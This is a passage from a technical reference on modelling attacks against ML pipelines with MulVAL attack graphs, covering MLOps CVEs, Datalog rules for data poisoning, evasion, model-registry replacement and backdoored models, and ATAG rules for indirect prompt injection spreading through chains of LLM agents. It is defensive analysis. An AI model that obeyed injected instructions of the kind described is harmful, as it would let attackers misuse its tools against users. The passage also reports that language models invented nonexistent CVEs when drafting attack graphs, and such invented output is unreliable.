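The tools that run a pipeline have bugs of their own. The security company JFrog studied six popular open-source MLOps platforms and disclosed more than 20 CVEs, described in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024). MLflow, a widely used platform that includes a model registry, had accumulated 38 CVEs of high or critical severity in two years, including one that let attackers run code without logging in. Jenkins, an older tool for automating ordinary software builds, had far fewer. JFrog attributes the difference to the ML platforms being newer, at most about five years old, and to AI experts usually not being security experts.

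These bugs fit MulVAL's existing vocabulary, since each has a CVE entry and a scanner may detect it. JFrog also describes "inherent vulnerabilities", which come from how a file format or tool is meant to work. Most model formats in use at the time could run code when the file was loaded. Hugging Face's library for downloading data sets ran a script from the remote repository by default until version 2.20.0. These flaws generally get neither a CVE nor a patch.

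Some missing protections fall between software vulnerabilities and intended behavior. In the default configurations of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, anybody who could reach the platform over the network could run code on it, because these platforms are designed to run pipeline code and did not authenticate users. Most such gaps have no CVE. One in Ray, a platform for distributed computing, did receive a CVE, but Ray's maintainers disputed it because they expect users to run Ray only in a strictly controlled network. Attackers later exploited the gap on thousands of servers.

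The analyst therefore has to add facts that no CVE scan would produce. In the example, the model registry has no planted weakness, but if the model's file is in a format that runs code on loading, anyone who can write to the registry can run code on the prediction service an hour later. A fact that records the format would let a rule express this. It also matters whether models share a container, the isolated environment in which a program runs. JFrog found that KServe isolated its models well, while Seldon Core put them all in one container, where a malicious model could alter or steal the others.

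A later, larger count covers CVEs that ML developers discussed, rather than bugs in the platforms' own code. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, searched the issue trackers of ML projects on GitHub for security terms and found 834 valid CVEs in 86 repositories. The most common types were denial of service, poor input checking, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Many were bugs in shared software such as the encryption library OpenSSL or the Linux kernel. Neither study gives separate counts for the training, registry and serving tools in use in 2026. Together the studies suggest that an analyst should scan a pipeline's dependencies as carefully as the platform itself.

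A CVE entry also needs translating before it is useful as a fact. One MLflow bug, CVE-2024-3099, allows two models in the registry to have what amounts to the same name, so a service may load the wrong one. Its CVSS entry records a limited loss of integrity and availability, but not that an attacker could replace a model. Foundjem and colleagues used one language model to classify their CVEs by threat type and a second, GPT-4o, to review the uncertain cases. The first model misclassified this bug as model extraction, and GPT-4o corrected it to model registry poisoning. On 200 CVEs labelled by people, the review raised the macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.71 to 0.87. That is good enough for a first draft of the facts, but a wrong threat type would make the attack path lead to the wrong place.

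### Facts that do not match

Even correct information can be entered into MulVAL incorrectly. The published description of the example system illustrates the kind of mistake that can occur, because its port numbers are inconsistent. Bitton and colleagues write that the prediction service is reachable on port 80, that the outer firewall admits traffic to it on port 8080, and that the attacker reaches it on port 3036 in the evasion attack. The feature store listens on port 3036, but the inner firewall admits connections to it on port 3306, the usual port for MySQL, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The generated graph contains both attack paths, so the input files were presumably consistent.

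An analyst who copied the component descriptions and firewall entries exactly would get a different result. From the firewall entry, MulVAL derives that the attacker can send traffic to the prediction service on port 8080. The rule for query access requires the attacker to reach the port in the prediction-service fact, which would now be 80. The port numbers differ, so the rule does not apply. Datalog gives no warning, because most combinations of facts fail to match and nothing in the program indicates that this one should have matched.

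The effect depends on which port is wrong:

| Ports that disagree | Evasion through queries | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Found | Found |
| Feature store only | Found | Missing |
| Prediction service only | Missing | Missing |
| Both | Missing | Missing |

The third row may be surprising, because the poisoning attack goes through the web server and the feature store. But the attacker must still send the chosen input to the poisoned model, and the poisoning rule includes this as a precondition. One wrong digit in the facts about the prediction service therefore leaves the graph empty.

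Datalog rules can fail to connect facts that are written inconsistently. In Bitton and colleagues' listings, one rule uses a model fact with six terms and another uses one with seven, and Datalog treats these as unrelated. Inconsistent machine names are a more likely problem in a company that combines several sources. A scanner may list the feature store by its IP address while the registry uses its host name, and no rule will connect the two until somebody translates one into the other.

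Some errors add attack paths instead of removing them. MulVAL runs on a Prolog engine, which reads capitalized names as variables. If an analyst writes "WebServer" in a firewall fact, the name can stand for any machine, so the fact lets the internet reach port 80 on every machine in the company. This mistake is easier to catch than a missing path because the graph fills with attacks that look absurd.

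A few checks can find mismatches before the analysis. This one lists every firewall entry that leads to a port on which no program listens:

```
danglingEntry(Host, Port) :-
    hacl(_, Host, Protocol, Port),
    \+ networkService(Host, _, Protocol, Port, _).
```

The sign "\\+" means "there is no", and an underscore stands for any value. With the mismatched ports, the check would flag both the prediction service and the feature store. It cannot detect a connection missing from the facts, because there is nothing to compare. To catch such gaps, the analyst can pick a few connections that are known to work, such as a customer's request to the prediction service, and confirm that MulVAL derives them.

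### What the closed world leaves out

These errors stay hidden because Datalog treats any missing fact as false. This closed-world assumption works for a complete list, such as a railway timetable, but a list of known vulnerabilities is never complete. When the facts contain no bug for a program, MulVAL treats the program as having none, even though there may be a bug that the scanner missed or that nobody has discovered yet.

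*MIRAGE* (Tayouri, Nachum and Shabtai, 2023) describes a system that automatically builds facts about the software inside routers, cameras and similar devices. The system unpacks a device's software, finds the programs that communicate with the outside world and with each other, identifies their versions and looks up the matching CVEs. Of 703 device software images, 57 produced no graph, which Tayouri and colleagues took to mean that those images had no vulnerable entry points. But their tools could not determine the version of every program, and without a version it is hard to tell which CVEs apply, so some of the 57 may have vulnerable entry points that the tools missed.

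An analyst can record, alongside the bug facts, when a scanner last examined each machine and whether it had login credentials. This distinguishes machines with no detected bugs from machines that were not properly scanned. An empty graph is fairly reassuring if it comes from last night's credentialed scan, but it means very little if half the machines have no scan date.

New discoveries are the harder problem, because they can make a correct set of facts wrong overnight. MLflow's 38 serious CVEs in two years come to about 1.6 a month, so a graph based on a month-old scan of an MLflow server would have missed one or two on average, though not all of them would affect the installed version or help an attacker in that particular network. AI systems that search code for flaws can raise this rate. If it tripled, the same scan would have missed nearly five, and an organisation would have to scan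 three times as often to keep its graph as accurate as before. Scanning is also the slower part of building the graph. In the automated system that *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* describes, the median run spent 12.4 seconds on scanning and preparing facts and 2.7 seconds on MulVAL's reasoning, for targets far smaller than a company network.

Facts about a pipeline go out of date at different rates. The link between a model and its training data changes only when somebody edits the pipeline, so a code change can trigger an update to that fact. Firewall entries and permissions change more often, and new CVEs appear daily. Storing the source and date of each fact lets the analyst refresh outdated facts without rebuilding everything.

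More frequent scanning still finds only known bugs. MulVAL's hypothetical bugs help account for undiscovered ones. Tayouri and colleagues assumed an undiscovered bug in every open-source program that had ever had a CVE, then used known CVEs for the attack steps that followed. In one Netgear router, a hypothetical bug in the web server gave an attacker routes to six other vulnerable programs.

In the example system, the analyst could patch Apache and then assume an undiscovered bug in the prediction service's software. The poisoning path would return because the inner firewall also lets the prediction service connect to the feature store, so an attacker who controls that machine can exploit the SQL injection bug. Fixing the SQL injection bug would protect the training data against both routes. Analysts should assume one such bug at a time, because if every program has a hypothetical bug, nearly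 every machine is reachable and the graph no longer helps to set priorities.

### Language models that build the graph

Writing all of this takes time and expertise. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how much of it language models can do. The experiments divided the work very differently.

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models to produce entire attack graphs for cars. The models first extracted components, flaws and connections from 12,786 CVEs and 140 reports of car-security incidents to build a knowledge base. To build a graph, a model received a description of a car's electronics and related material from the knowledge base, then wrote a chain of attack steps as a structured file. This process did not use MulVAL's rules or reasoning engine.

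The test cases were four published hacks, of a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. Pi and colleagues removed each hack's own reports from the knowledge base and hid the car's make and model. Eight language models attempted each case ten times, which gave 320 graphs. The main score measured whether an attacker could follow the chain, and once a step failed, all later steps scored zero. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 out of 100 and the five open-weight models 39.2. All eight date from 2025 or shortly after, and stronger models have since replaced them.

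The models were good at the beginnings and ends of attacks. Steps for getting into the car were at least partly right in 95% of cases, and steps for affecting its driving functions in 98.8%. Steps in the middle, for running code on the car's computers, were at least partly right in 15%. These depend on details of particular software, such as a bug in one Bluetooth library on the Nissan, that models cannot work out from a general description. No model gave a fully correct version of the Jeep step that makes the attacker's access permanent, because it requires knowledge of that system's files.

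The most serious problem was that the models invented elements, such as a CVE number that does not exist or a protocol that the car does not use. At least one invented element appeared in 76.9% of the graphs, with rates from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. A fabricated flaw is worse than a missing one in one respect, because a team can spend days trying to fix it. Pi and colleagues conclude that experts still have to check whether each attack is feasible and remove the invented parts. The models cost at most about nine cents per graph, a tiny fraction of the cost of that checking.

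The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, models did about as well without a knowledge base (47.8 on average) as with the full system (46.6), so they may have been drawing on their training data, which could include published accounts of these famous hacks. Second, the main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested and scored highest. Two other models judged half of the cases and ranked the graphs similarly (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.84), which eases that concern but does not show whether human experts would agree.

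In the second experiment, Oliver Stevanovic and Jasmin Wachter gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, the narrower job of writing attack rules for MulVAL in advance from descriptions of attack techniques. Ordinary programs then translated the output of three scanners into facts: Nmap for open ports and services, Trivy for known bugs, and Semgrep for mistakes in source code. MulVAL applied the rules to the facts. The models had to reuse a vocabulary reviewed by a person, so that rules written separately would fit together. People also inspected the rules for web attacks and checked the predicates for duplicates.

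Stevanovic and Wachter tested the system on 54 web-hacking challenges, having listed the flaws that each intended solution uses. Every time, it produced a graph leading to a successful break-in. The paths included all of the listed flaws in 28 challenges but none of them in 24. On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph had nothing to do with the intended solution. Some of those may describe real attacks that the challenge designers never thought of, but nobody checked. A full graph can therefore mislead, as an empty one can, because it may omit the actual weakness.

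Stevanovic and Wachter could not say how many of the failures came from the scanners, the translation or the rules. They also did not measure how accurate the rules were on their own. The flaw that the paths missed most often was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other users' browsers.

The second division of labour seems better suited to a pipeline, although the scores of the two experiments are not comparable. When programs write the facts from scanner output, a language model cannot invent a machine or a CVE. It can make mistakes only in the rules, which a person can review once and reuse. But scanners provide few of the facts that matter most here, such as which model learns from which data. A language model could propose those from the pipeline's code, and a program could reject any proposal that names a machine, file or model missing from the scan and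 the registry. That check would catch invented names but not a wrong link between two real ones.

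## Writing rules for attacks on data, training and serving

The 21 facts describe the example system and include no attacks. MulVAL's standard rules take the attacker as far as running code on the web server and sending traffic to the feature store and the prediction service. The extension by Bitton and colleagues adds three layers of rules. The first turns ordinary privileges, such as reading a file, into access to part of the ML pipeline. The second turns access into knowledge of the model. The third contains the attack rules, which combine access, knowledge and the model's weaknesses.

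Putting access rules and attack rules in separate layers saves work. Most of the 21 techniques that Bitton and colleagues review require query access, and the rules for these techniques do not need to specify how the attacker got it. If a new way to get it appears, such as a leaked key for the prediction service, the analyst writes one new access rule, and every attack rule that requires query access can use the result.

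### Turning privileges into access

Here are two of the access rules, simplified to fit the 21 facts:

```
modelAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, read) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Pipeline, _, Model, Host, _, _),
    accessFile(Attacker, Host, read, Model).

queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Type, full) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    predictionService(Pipeline, Model, _, Host, _,
                      Protocol, Port, Type),
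    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port).
```

An attacker who can read a model's file on the machine that stores it gains access to the model. MulVAL represents this ability with its standard `accessFile` privilege, which an attacker can gain by running code under an account with the right permissions. The model's label must be its file path, or the statements will not match.

An attacker who can send traffic to the prediction service's port gets query access. The type of answer, "decision" or "score", comes from the prediction-service fact. The word "full" means that no tight limit applies to the number of queries. The query-access rule printed by Bitton and colleagues omits this word, although their attack rules require it.

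This rule gives query access to anybody who can reach the port, even if the service requires a key. That is acceptable in the example, where the attacker poses as a legitimate client. For a service with individual accounts, the analyst should add a precondition that the attacker has an account, and can then enter a stolen key as a fact. The printed rule also has a precondition named `aclH`, which seems to be an entry in the server's own access list. The 21 facts contain no such entry, so an analyst who keeps this precondition has to add one.

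Bitton and colleagues do not print a rule for the step in which SQL injection gives the attacker write access to the training data. One that would work is:

```
trainingDataAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Data,
                   write, limited) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    trainingData(Pipeline, Model, Data, Host),
    networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, _),
    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port),
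    vulExists(Host, _, Program,
              remoteExploit, dataModification).
```

MulVAL's original rules derived no further attack steps from a bug that only alters data. Here, an attacker can use such a bug to affect the model, because the `trainingData` fact connects the machine to the model's training data. The analyst needs similar rules for an attacker who runs code on the feature store, has a stolen database password, or controls a job that writes to the store. If one of these rules is missing, the graph will omit a real attack path.

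### Turning access into knowledge

An attacker can know the model from reading its file or because the model is public, and Bitton and colleagues write one rule for each case. The rule for the file is:

```
modelKnowledge(Attacker, Pipeline, Model) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Pipeline, _, Model, _, _, _),
    modelAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, _).
```

The underscore in the last line accepts any level of access, including write access. Some registries have accounts, such as a training job's, that can upload a model but not download one. An attacker who stole such an account would count as knowing a model they have never seen. Replacing the underscore with "read" fixes this.

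Knowledge of the model matters mainly for evasion attacks that use its internal parameters. A rule for these attacks would require model knowledge and query access. The monotonicity assumption means the attacker never loses this knowledge, even though the model in the example changes every hour. The error is probably small, because successive versions are usually similar enough that inputs crafted for one also work on the next.

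### The evasion rule

The rule for a label-only evasion attack like HopSkipJump has five preconditions:

```
evasionAttack(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host, _, _),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host,
             evasionVulnerability),
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, decision, full),
    taskKnowledge(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, _).
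```

`malicious` restricts the rule to people the analyst has marked as attackers, so ordinary customers do not appear in the graph. `model` requires that the model exists, and `vulModel` requires that crafted inputs can fool it. Query access is "full" because the attack probes the model many times. Task knowledge can be at any level, since the attacker needs only a general idea of what the model does.

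In the example, four of the five preconditions are facts. MulVAL derives the fifth, query access, from the attacker's location and the outer firewall's entry for the prediction service. No precondition is a software bug, so patching does not affect this rule.

### The poisoning rule

An attacker can also reach the same goal by poisoning the training data. This rule has the same conclusion as the evasion rule, and either one is enough:

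```
evasionAttack(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host, Data, _),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host,
             transferabilityVulnerability),
    taskKnowledge(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, full),
    surrogateDataAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, full),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host,
             poisoningVulnerability),
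    trainingDataAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Data,
                       write, limited),
    labeledDataAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, _,
                      write, limited),
    modelRetrainedContinuously(Pipeline, Model),
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, decision, limited).
```

The table lists the ten preconditions in the same order.

| Precondition | What it stands for | Source in the example |
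|---|---|---|
| `malicious` | This person is an attacker | Fact |
| `model` | The model exists and learns from this data | Fact |
| Transferability weakness | Records crafted against a stand-in model also work on this one | Fact |
| `taskKnowledge` | The attacker knows what the model does | Fact |
| `surrogateDataAccess` | The attacker has data for training the stand-in | Fact |
| Poisoning weakness | Altered records change what the model learns | Fact |
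| `trainingDataAccess` | The attacker can change some training records | Derived through two software bugs |
| `labeledDataAccess` | The attacker can change their labels | Derived from access to the records |
| `modelRetrainedContinuously` | The model will learn from the changed records | Fact |
| `queryAccess` | The attacker can submit the chosen input | Derived from network access |

Write access to the training data is the only privilege here that the attacker must break in to get. The other conditions in the example hold from the start, so whether this attack is possible depends on the security of the training data. "Limited" access is enough because these attacks change only a few records.

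The retraining fact is narrower than the condition it stands for, which is that a model will eventually learn from the altered records. If a team retrains a model by hand every quarter, nobody would describe it as continuously retrained, and the rule would not apply, though the poisoned records would reach the model within three months. The same goes for a pipeline that retrains only when performance falls. Bitton and colleagues have a fact for that kind of trigger, but no printed rule connects it to the poisoning attack. One line would do it:

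```
modelRetrainedContinuously(Pipeline, Model) :-
    triggerModelTraining(Pipeline, Model, _, _).
```

The requirement to write labels is also too strict. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker changes only the records and leaves their labels correct, which helps the changes pass human review. To include this attack, an analyst needs a second version of the rule without the eighth precondition. The requirement makes no difference in the example if the labels are in the same database as the records. The 21 facts do not include a separate set of labels, so the analyst has to add a short rule that grants access to the labels along with the records.

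The rule has no precondition about data validation, although a check on incoming records might catch the poisoned ones. If the rule required a fact that a data set is unvalidated, and the analyst forgot to write that fact, the attack would disappear from the graph, because the closed-world assumption treats missing facts as false. It is safer for people to record which data sets have a validation step, and for a small program to write the "unvalidated" fact for all the others. A forgotten entry then leaves an extra attack path, which somebody will probably notice and question.

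Each rule also has only one conclusion. Poisoning that ruins a model's overall accuracy is both tampering and denial of service, so it needs two rules with nearly the same preconditions. An analyst who corrects one can easily forget the other.

### Checking that the rules connect

The rules above use consistent names. The listings in Bitton and colleagues' preprint do not:

| Statement | In one listing | In another |
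|---|---|---|
| A model exists | `model6`, with six terms | `model7`, with seven terms |
| The attacker can query | `queryAccess3`, with four terms | `queryAccess5`, with five terms |
| The attacker can send traffic | `netAccess4` | `netAccess5` |
| The model is public | `publicModel1` | `publicModel_p1` |

The number at the end of a name is probably meant to give the number of terms, but `queryAccess3` has four. Both attack rules require `model7` and `queryAccess5`, and nothing else in the listings produces either, so an analyst who entered the rules as printed would find no attack on any model, however badly protected the system was.

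As with the port numbers, the mismatches are probably only in the printed version. Bitton and colleagues offer the complete rule set as a download, which is a better starting point than the listings. The checks below are also worth running on those files and on any rules copied from their September 2023 journal version.

The check on names is the easiest to automate. A short program can list every statement that some rule requires but no rule concludes and no type of fact supplies. Run on the printed rules, it would flag `model7` and `queryAccess5`.

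Misspelt variables are harder to spot because the rules still load. The printed evasion rule has `PiplineID` in its conclusion and `PipelineID` in its preconditions. MulVAL treats these as different variables, so the conclusion holds for every pipeline, not just the one with the weak model. In the poisoning rule, `LabelsDataID` and `LabeledDataID` should be the same variable. Because they differ, write access to any set of labels recorded for the model is enough, even an old set that the training job no longer reads.

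Prolog compilers usually warn about a variable that occurs only once in a rule, which would catch all of these errors. But the printed evasion rule has five such variables, and four are harmless. Replacing those four with underscores leaves only the warning about the error.

A subtler problem is that words such as "full" and "limited" have no meaning for MulVAL beyond being different labels. The evasion rule requires full query access and the poisoning rule requires limited access. An attacker with full access can obviously do anything that limited access allows, but MulVAL cannot derive this without a rule. The same applies to the type of answer. Suppose the company changes its prediction service to return confidence scores as well as labels. Attackers now get more information, but the fact says "score" where both attack rules require "decision", so both attacks vanish from the graph. Two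 rules prevent this:

```
queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Type, limited) :-
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Type, full).

queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, decision, Level) :-
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, score, Level).
```

The remaining checks involve running the rules. For each attack rule, the analyst can write the smallest system in which the attack should succeed, confirm that it does, and then check that removing any one precondition makes the attack disappear. The poisoning rule takes eleven runs, or about half a minute at the speed of MulVAL's reasoning in Stevanovic and Wachter's experiment. The analyst can then give the attacker more access, more knowledge or an extra software bug to exploit. If any attack disappears when the attacker gets stronger, a rule is missing. This second test would have caught the problem with confidence scores.

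### Rules for the model registry

Bitton and colleagues' review covers attackers who break in and steal a model's file, but not those who break in and replace it. This reference adds the two rules below to fill this gap, and they are not part of the published extension.

```
% Control of the served model
servedModelControl(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Host) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    registryAccess(Attacker, Registry, write),
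    autoDeployment(Pipeline, Model, Registry, Host).

% Control of the serving machine
execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-
    servedModelControl(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Host),
    predictionService(Pipeline, Model, _, Host, Program,
                      Protocol, Port, _),
    networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, User),
    loadsCodeFormats(Program).
```

Under the upper rule, an attacker who can write to a registry controls any model that the pipeline automatically takes from it. Write access could come from a stolen account, a bug in the registry software, or code running on the registry's machine, and each needs its own short rule. If the attacker also has query access, another rule can derive a wrong output for an input of their choice. The attacker doesn't need surrogate data or any weakness in the original model, because they supply the model.

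`autoDeployment` should be true only if nothing between the registry and the prediction service would stop a replaced file. A cryptographic signature that the training server adds and the prediction service checks would stop it, unless the attacker can also get the signing key. Tests on held-out data are a weaker barrier because they would reject a model that performs badly, but a model with a backdoor can perform normally on everything except the attacker's chosen inputs.

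The lower rule covers file formats that can run code when loaded. Its last precondition describes the loading program rather than the model's current file, because an attacker who replaces the file also chooses its format. A team may store all its models in a safe format and still be exposed if its prediction service accepts an unsafe one. Restricting the service to formats that hold only numbers and settings blocks this rule but not the upper one, since the attacker can still swap in a different set of numbers.

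In the example, neither rule gives the outside attacker anything new. The inner firewall blocks connections to the registry, and the SQL injection bug lets them change data in the feature store but not run code there. An employee whose account can write to the registry gains much more. Assuming that the hourly deployment goes through the registry and that the prediction service accepts an unsafe format, the employee can run code on the prediction service. From there they can reach the feature store and use the SQL injection bug to alter the training data. That one permission therefore gives them control of the model, the machine that runs it, and the data for future models.

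The upper rule overstates how long the attacker's control lasts. A new model replaces the served one every hour, so the attacker has to replace it again each time or use the hour to gain more lasting control. Running code on the prediction service gives more lasting control, which is a good reason to fix the loading program first.

### When nearly every model is vulnerable

The biggest weakness of the extension is that the `vulModel` fact is either present or absent. Bitton and colleagues distinguish between full and limited access, but not between degrees of vulnerability to evasion. A yes-or-no fact suits a software bug, because a patch usually removes it. But an attacker with enough queries, time or freedom to change the input can fool nearly any model, and the known defences mostly just make evasion harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security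 Mitigations* reports that NIST urged researchers to develop better defences.

An honest analyst would therefore write the fact for every model, which makes it useless for comparing models. Leaving the fact out because one attack failed in a robustness test is worse, since the graph would then rule out every other evasion attack too. `transferabilityVulnerability` has a further problem, because whether crafted inputs carry over from one model to another depends on both models, and the defender has never seen the stand-in model.

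One repair is to write the fact only if the measured effort an attack takes is below a threshold. Suppose a test shows that a label-only attack typically needs 5,000 queries to fool the model, and the service allows each customer 1,000 queries a day. An attacker with one account needs five days, and an attacker with ten accounts needs half a day. The model counts as safe if the threshold is what one account can send in a day, but vulnerable if it is what one account can send in a month (30,000 queries). The threshold is an assumption about the attacker's patience and resources, so the analyst should set and record it along with the attacker's other abilities.

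A graded fact keeps more of this information. The analyst assigns the model a cost and the attacker a budget, and lists which budgets cover which costs:

```
covers(low, low).
covers(medium, low).
covers(medium, medium).
covers(high, low).
covers(high, medium).
covers(high, high).

evasionAttack(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host, _, _),
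    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Host,
             evasionVulnerability, Cost),
    queryAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, decision, full),
    taskKnowledge(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, _),
    budget(Attacker, Budget),
    covers(Budget, Cost).
```

An analyst can define a low budget as one account for a day, a medium budget as one account for a month, and a high budget as a hundred accounts for a month. Attacking the model in the test takes a medium budget. The analyst runs MulVAL once for each budget and reports the lowest one at which the attack appears. "An attacker with one account can do this within a month" is more useful than "the model is vulnerable to evasion". Reporting the budget also shows the effect of a defence. Cutting the daily allowance to 100 queries would raise the time needed from five days to fifty, so the attack would need a high budget instead of a medium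 one.

A test shows that an attack works with a given amount of effort, so the easiest attack needs that much or less, and a better technique can lower the figure at any time. The facts should record which attack the tester used and when. The effort also depends on the type of input. An attacker can change an image's pixels fairly freely, but an altered malicious program still has to run, so a test that changes only the numbers the model receives may find inputs that no real program could produce. The figure of 5,000 queries applies only to attackers without surrogate data, so the transfer attack needs a separate effort figure and a separate rule.

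Poisoning has the same problem, except that the difficulty depends on the share of altered records instead of the number of queries. A model trained on ten million records may be hard to poison by changing a hundred of them and easy to poison by changing a hundred thousand, but the single level "limited" covers both cases.

### Causes that add up

Training poses another difficulty that grading the facts does not remove. An attacker who replaces a program on a file server takes one action with one result, but a model's behaviour comes from all its training records together, and each has only a small influence.

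An attack graph with only AND and OR nodes cannot add up partial shares of the data, so the analyst has to work out beforehand which combinations are enough for an attack. Suppose that poisoning a model requires control of 1% of its records, and the attacker can alter 0.6% through the company's web server and a different 0.6% through an outside data supplier. The attacker needs both routes, so the rule must require both. If either share rises to 1%, that route is enough on its own and the rule becomes wrong.

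Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks on ML Systems*, argue that security analysis designed for company software and networks no longer suits machine-learning systems well. They set out a vision for addressing two challenges specific to machine learning, and describe the paper as an initial step. Anoop Singhal, a NIST researcher and one of the paper's authors, returned to the subject in *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2025). According to NIST's summary, updated in April 2026, existing ways of analysing cause and effect in security do not sufficiently handle the new causal relationships that machine learning introduces. The 2025 paper presents a new way to model them and applies it to a running example.

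MulVAL's rules record what an attacker gains at each step, while a causal model records which parts of a system influence which others. A causal model can therefore in principle represent how an altered record leads to a wrong prediction, a process that the poisoning rule reduces to a single step from write access and retraining to the attack. A causal model could also help after an incident, when the company has a wrong prediction and needs to find the records or inputs behind it. MulVAL instead starts from an attacker's initial position and derives what they could do.

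For an analyst who has to assess a system now, the MulVAL extension is more practical because it connects attacks on the model to the firewalls an attacker would first have to get past and the software bugs they would have to exploit. The causal view is still useful for reviewing the rules. Where a rule links a small change in the data directly to a change in the model's behaviour, the analyst should ask how much data the attacker must change and whether several sources could contribute.

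### How much attack behaviour the rules cover

A working rule set can still omit most of what attackers do. The original MulVAL rules covered a limited set of attacks, and later authors published additions in separate papers. Only about 4% of the papers that mention MulVAL add rules, so finding all the published rules used to require searching through hundreds of papers. Tayouri and colleagues collected the rules in a public spreadsheet and matched each one to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

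Matching rules to ATT&CK techniques shows which kinds of intrusion have no rule. ATT&CK also lists ways to detect and prevent each technique, so an analyst can attach this advice to the corresponding step in a graph. But ATT&CK does not cover attacks on models, so a rule set could match every entry in it and still have no rules for evasion or poisoning.

An analyst can repeat the exercise with ATLAS, which has about five times as many techniques as Bitton and colleagues review. MulVAL's standard rules may already cover the techniques used in ordinary intrusions, but the newer techniques for attacking language models and agents need new rules.

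Names become a problem again when rules from many papers are combined in one file. Authors may use different words for the same privilege, or the same word with a different number of terms, so rules that worked in their own papers may not connect. Tayouri and colleagues organise the extensions under shared concepts, which helps find such overlaps, but somebody still has to translate the statements and test the result.

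Coverage counts are also easy to inflate. A rule counts as covering a technique even if its preconditions can never be met, so the evasion rule as Bitton and colleagues printed it would count as covering evasion. A rule may also describe only one of a technique's many variants. It is more informative to count a technique as covered only if its rule finds the attack in a small, purpose-built test system, and to record which variant the test used.

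## Adding language-model applications and agents

In the example system, poisoned records affect the model only after the next training run, but a language model can change its behaviour as soon as it reads something. It receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a customer's e-mail can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text comes from a source that the model consults.

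Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, trace prompt injection to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep instructions separate from content. SQL injection has the same cause, since a database can also mistake outside text for commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the text and the command separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the defences against SQL injection as mature and lists prompt injection as an open problem. An analyst can't expect a patch to remove this weakness from the attack graph's facts.

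The harm a language model can cause depends on what it can do. A chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, such as a mail program or a database, to complete a task. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which servers describe their tools in ordinary language and the agent chooses among them. A file reader and an e-mail sender are each harmless alone, but an agent that has both can send private files to a stranger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an agent cannot read sensitive data but can approve somebody else's access to it. Reviewing permissions one at a time misses both problems, just as listing bugs separately misses the attack paths that combine them.

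In an application with several agents, one agent's output is the next agent's input, so injected text can reach agents that never interact directly with anything outside the application.

### Facts and rules for a chain of agents

*ATAG*, which Parth Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University published in 2025, extends MulVAL to such applications. It leaves the reasoning engine alone and adds facts and rules. These are the facts:

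| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | The agent that receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent` | The agent that delivers the result, as text or as an action |
| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another |
| `dataFlow` | Two agents exchange data through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | An agent exchanges data with the internet, a mail server or another outside service |
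| `execCode` | A tool that the agent can use |
| `llmEngine` | The language model that the agent runs on |
| `vulExists` | An attack procedure that works on that model |
| `missingGuardrail` | A protection that the agent lacks, such as a filter on its input |

One chain of rules covers misinformation, in which the application gives its user false and harmful advice. Slightly simplified, it reads:

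```
vulnerableToPromptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousLinkInjection,
              llmJailbreak, _, _),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization).

vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(Agent) :-
    vulnerableToPromptInjection(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent, _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousExternalInteraction,
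              llmJailbreak, _, _),
    externalInteraction(Agent, internet, _, _).

vulnerableToMisinformation(Agent) :-
    outputAgent(Agent, _),
    vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent, _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousContentRetrieval,
              retrievalContentCrafting, _, _).
```

An attacker puts a link in the request that the input agent receives, and no filter removes it. The next agent can reach the internet and follows the link. The last agent bases its answer on the page's contents. The `hacl` facts let the attack pass from one agent to the next, as firewall entries do in a network.

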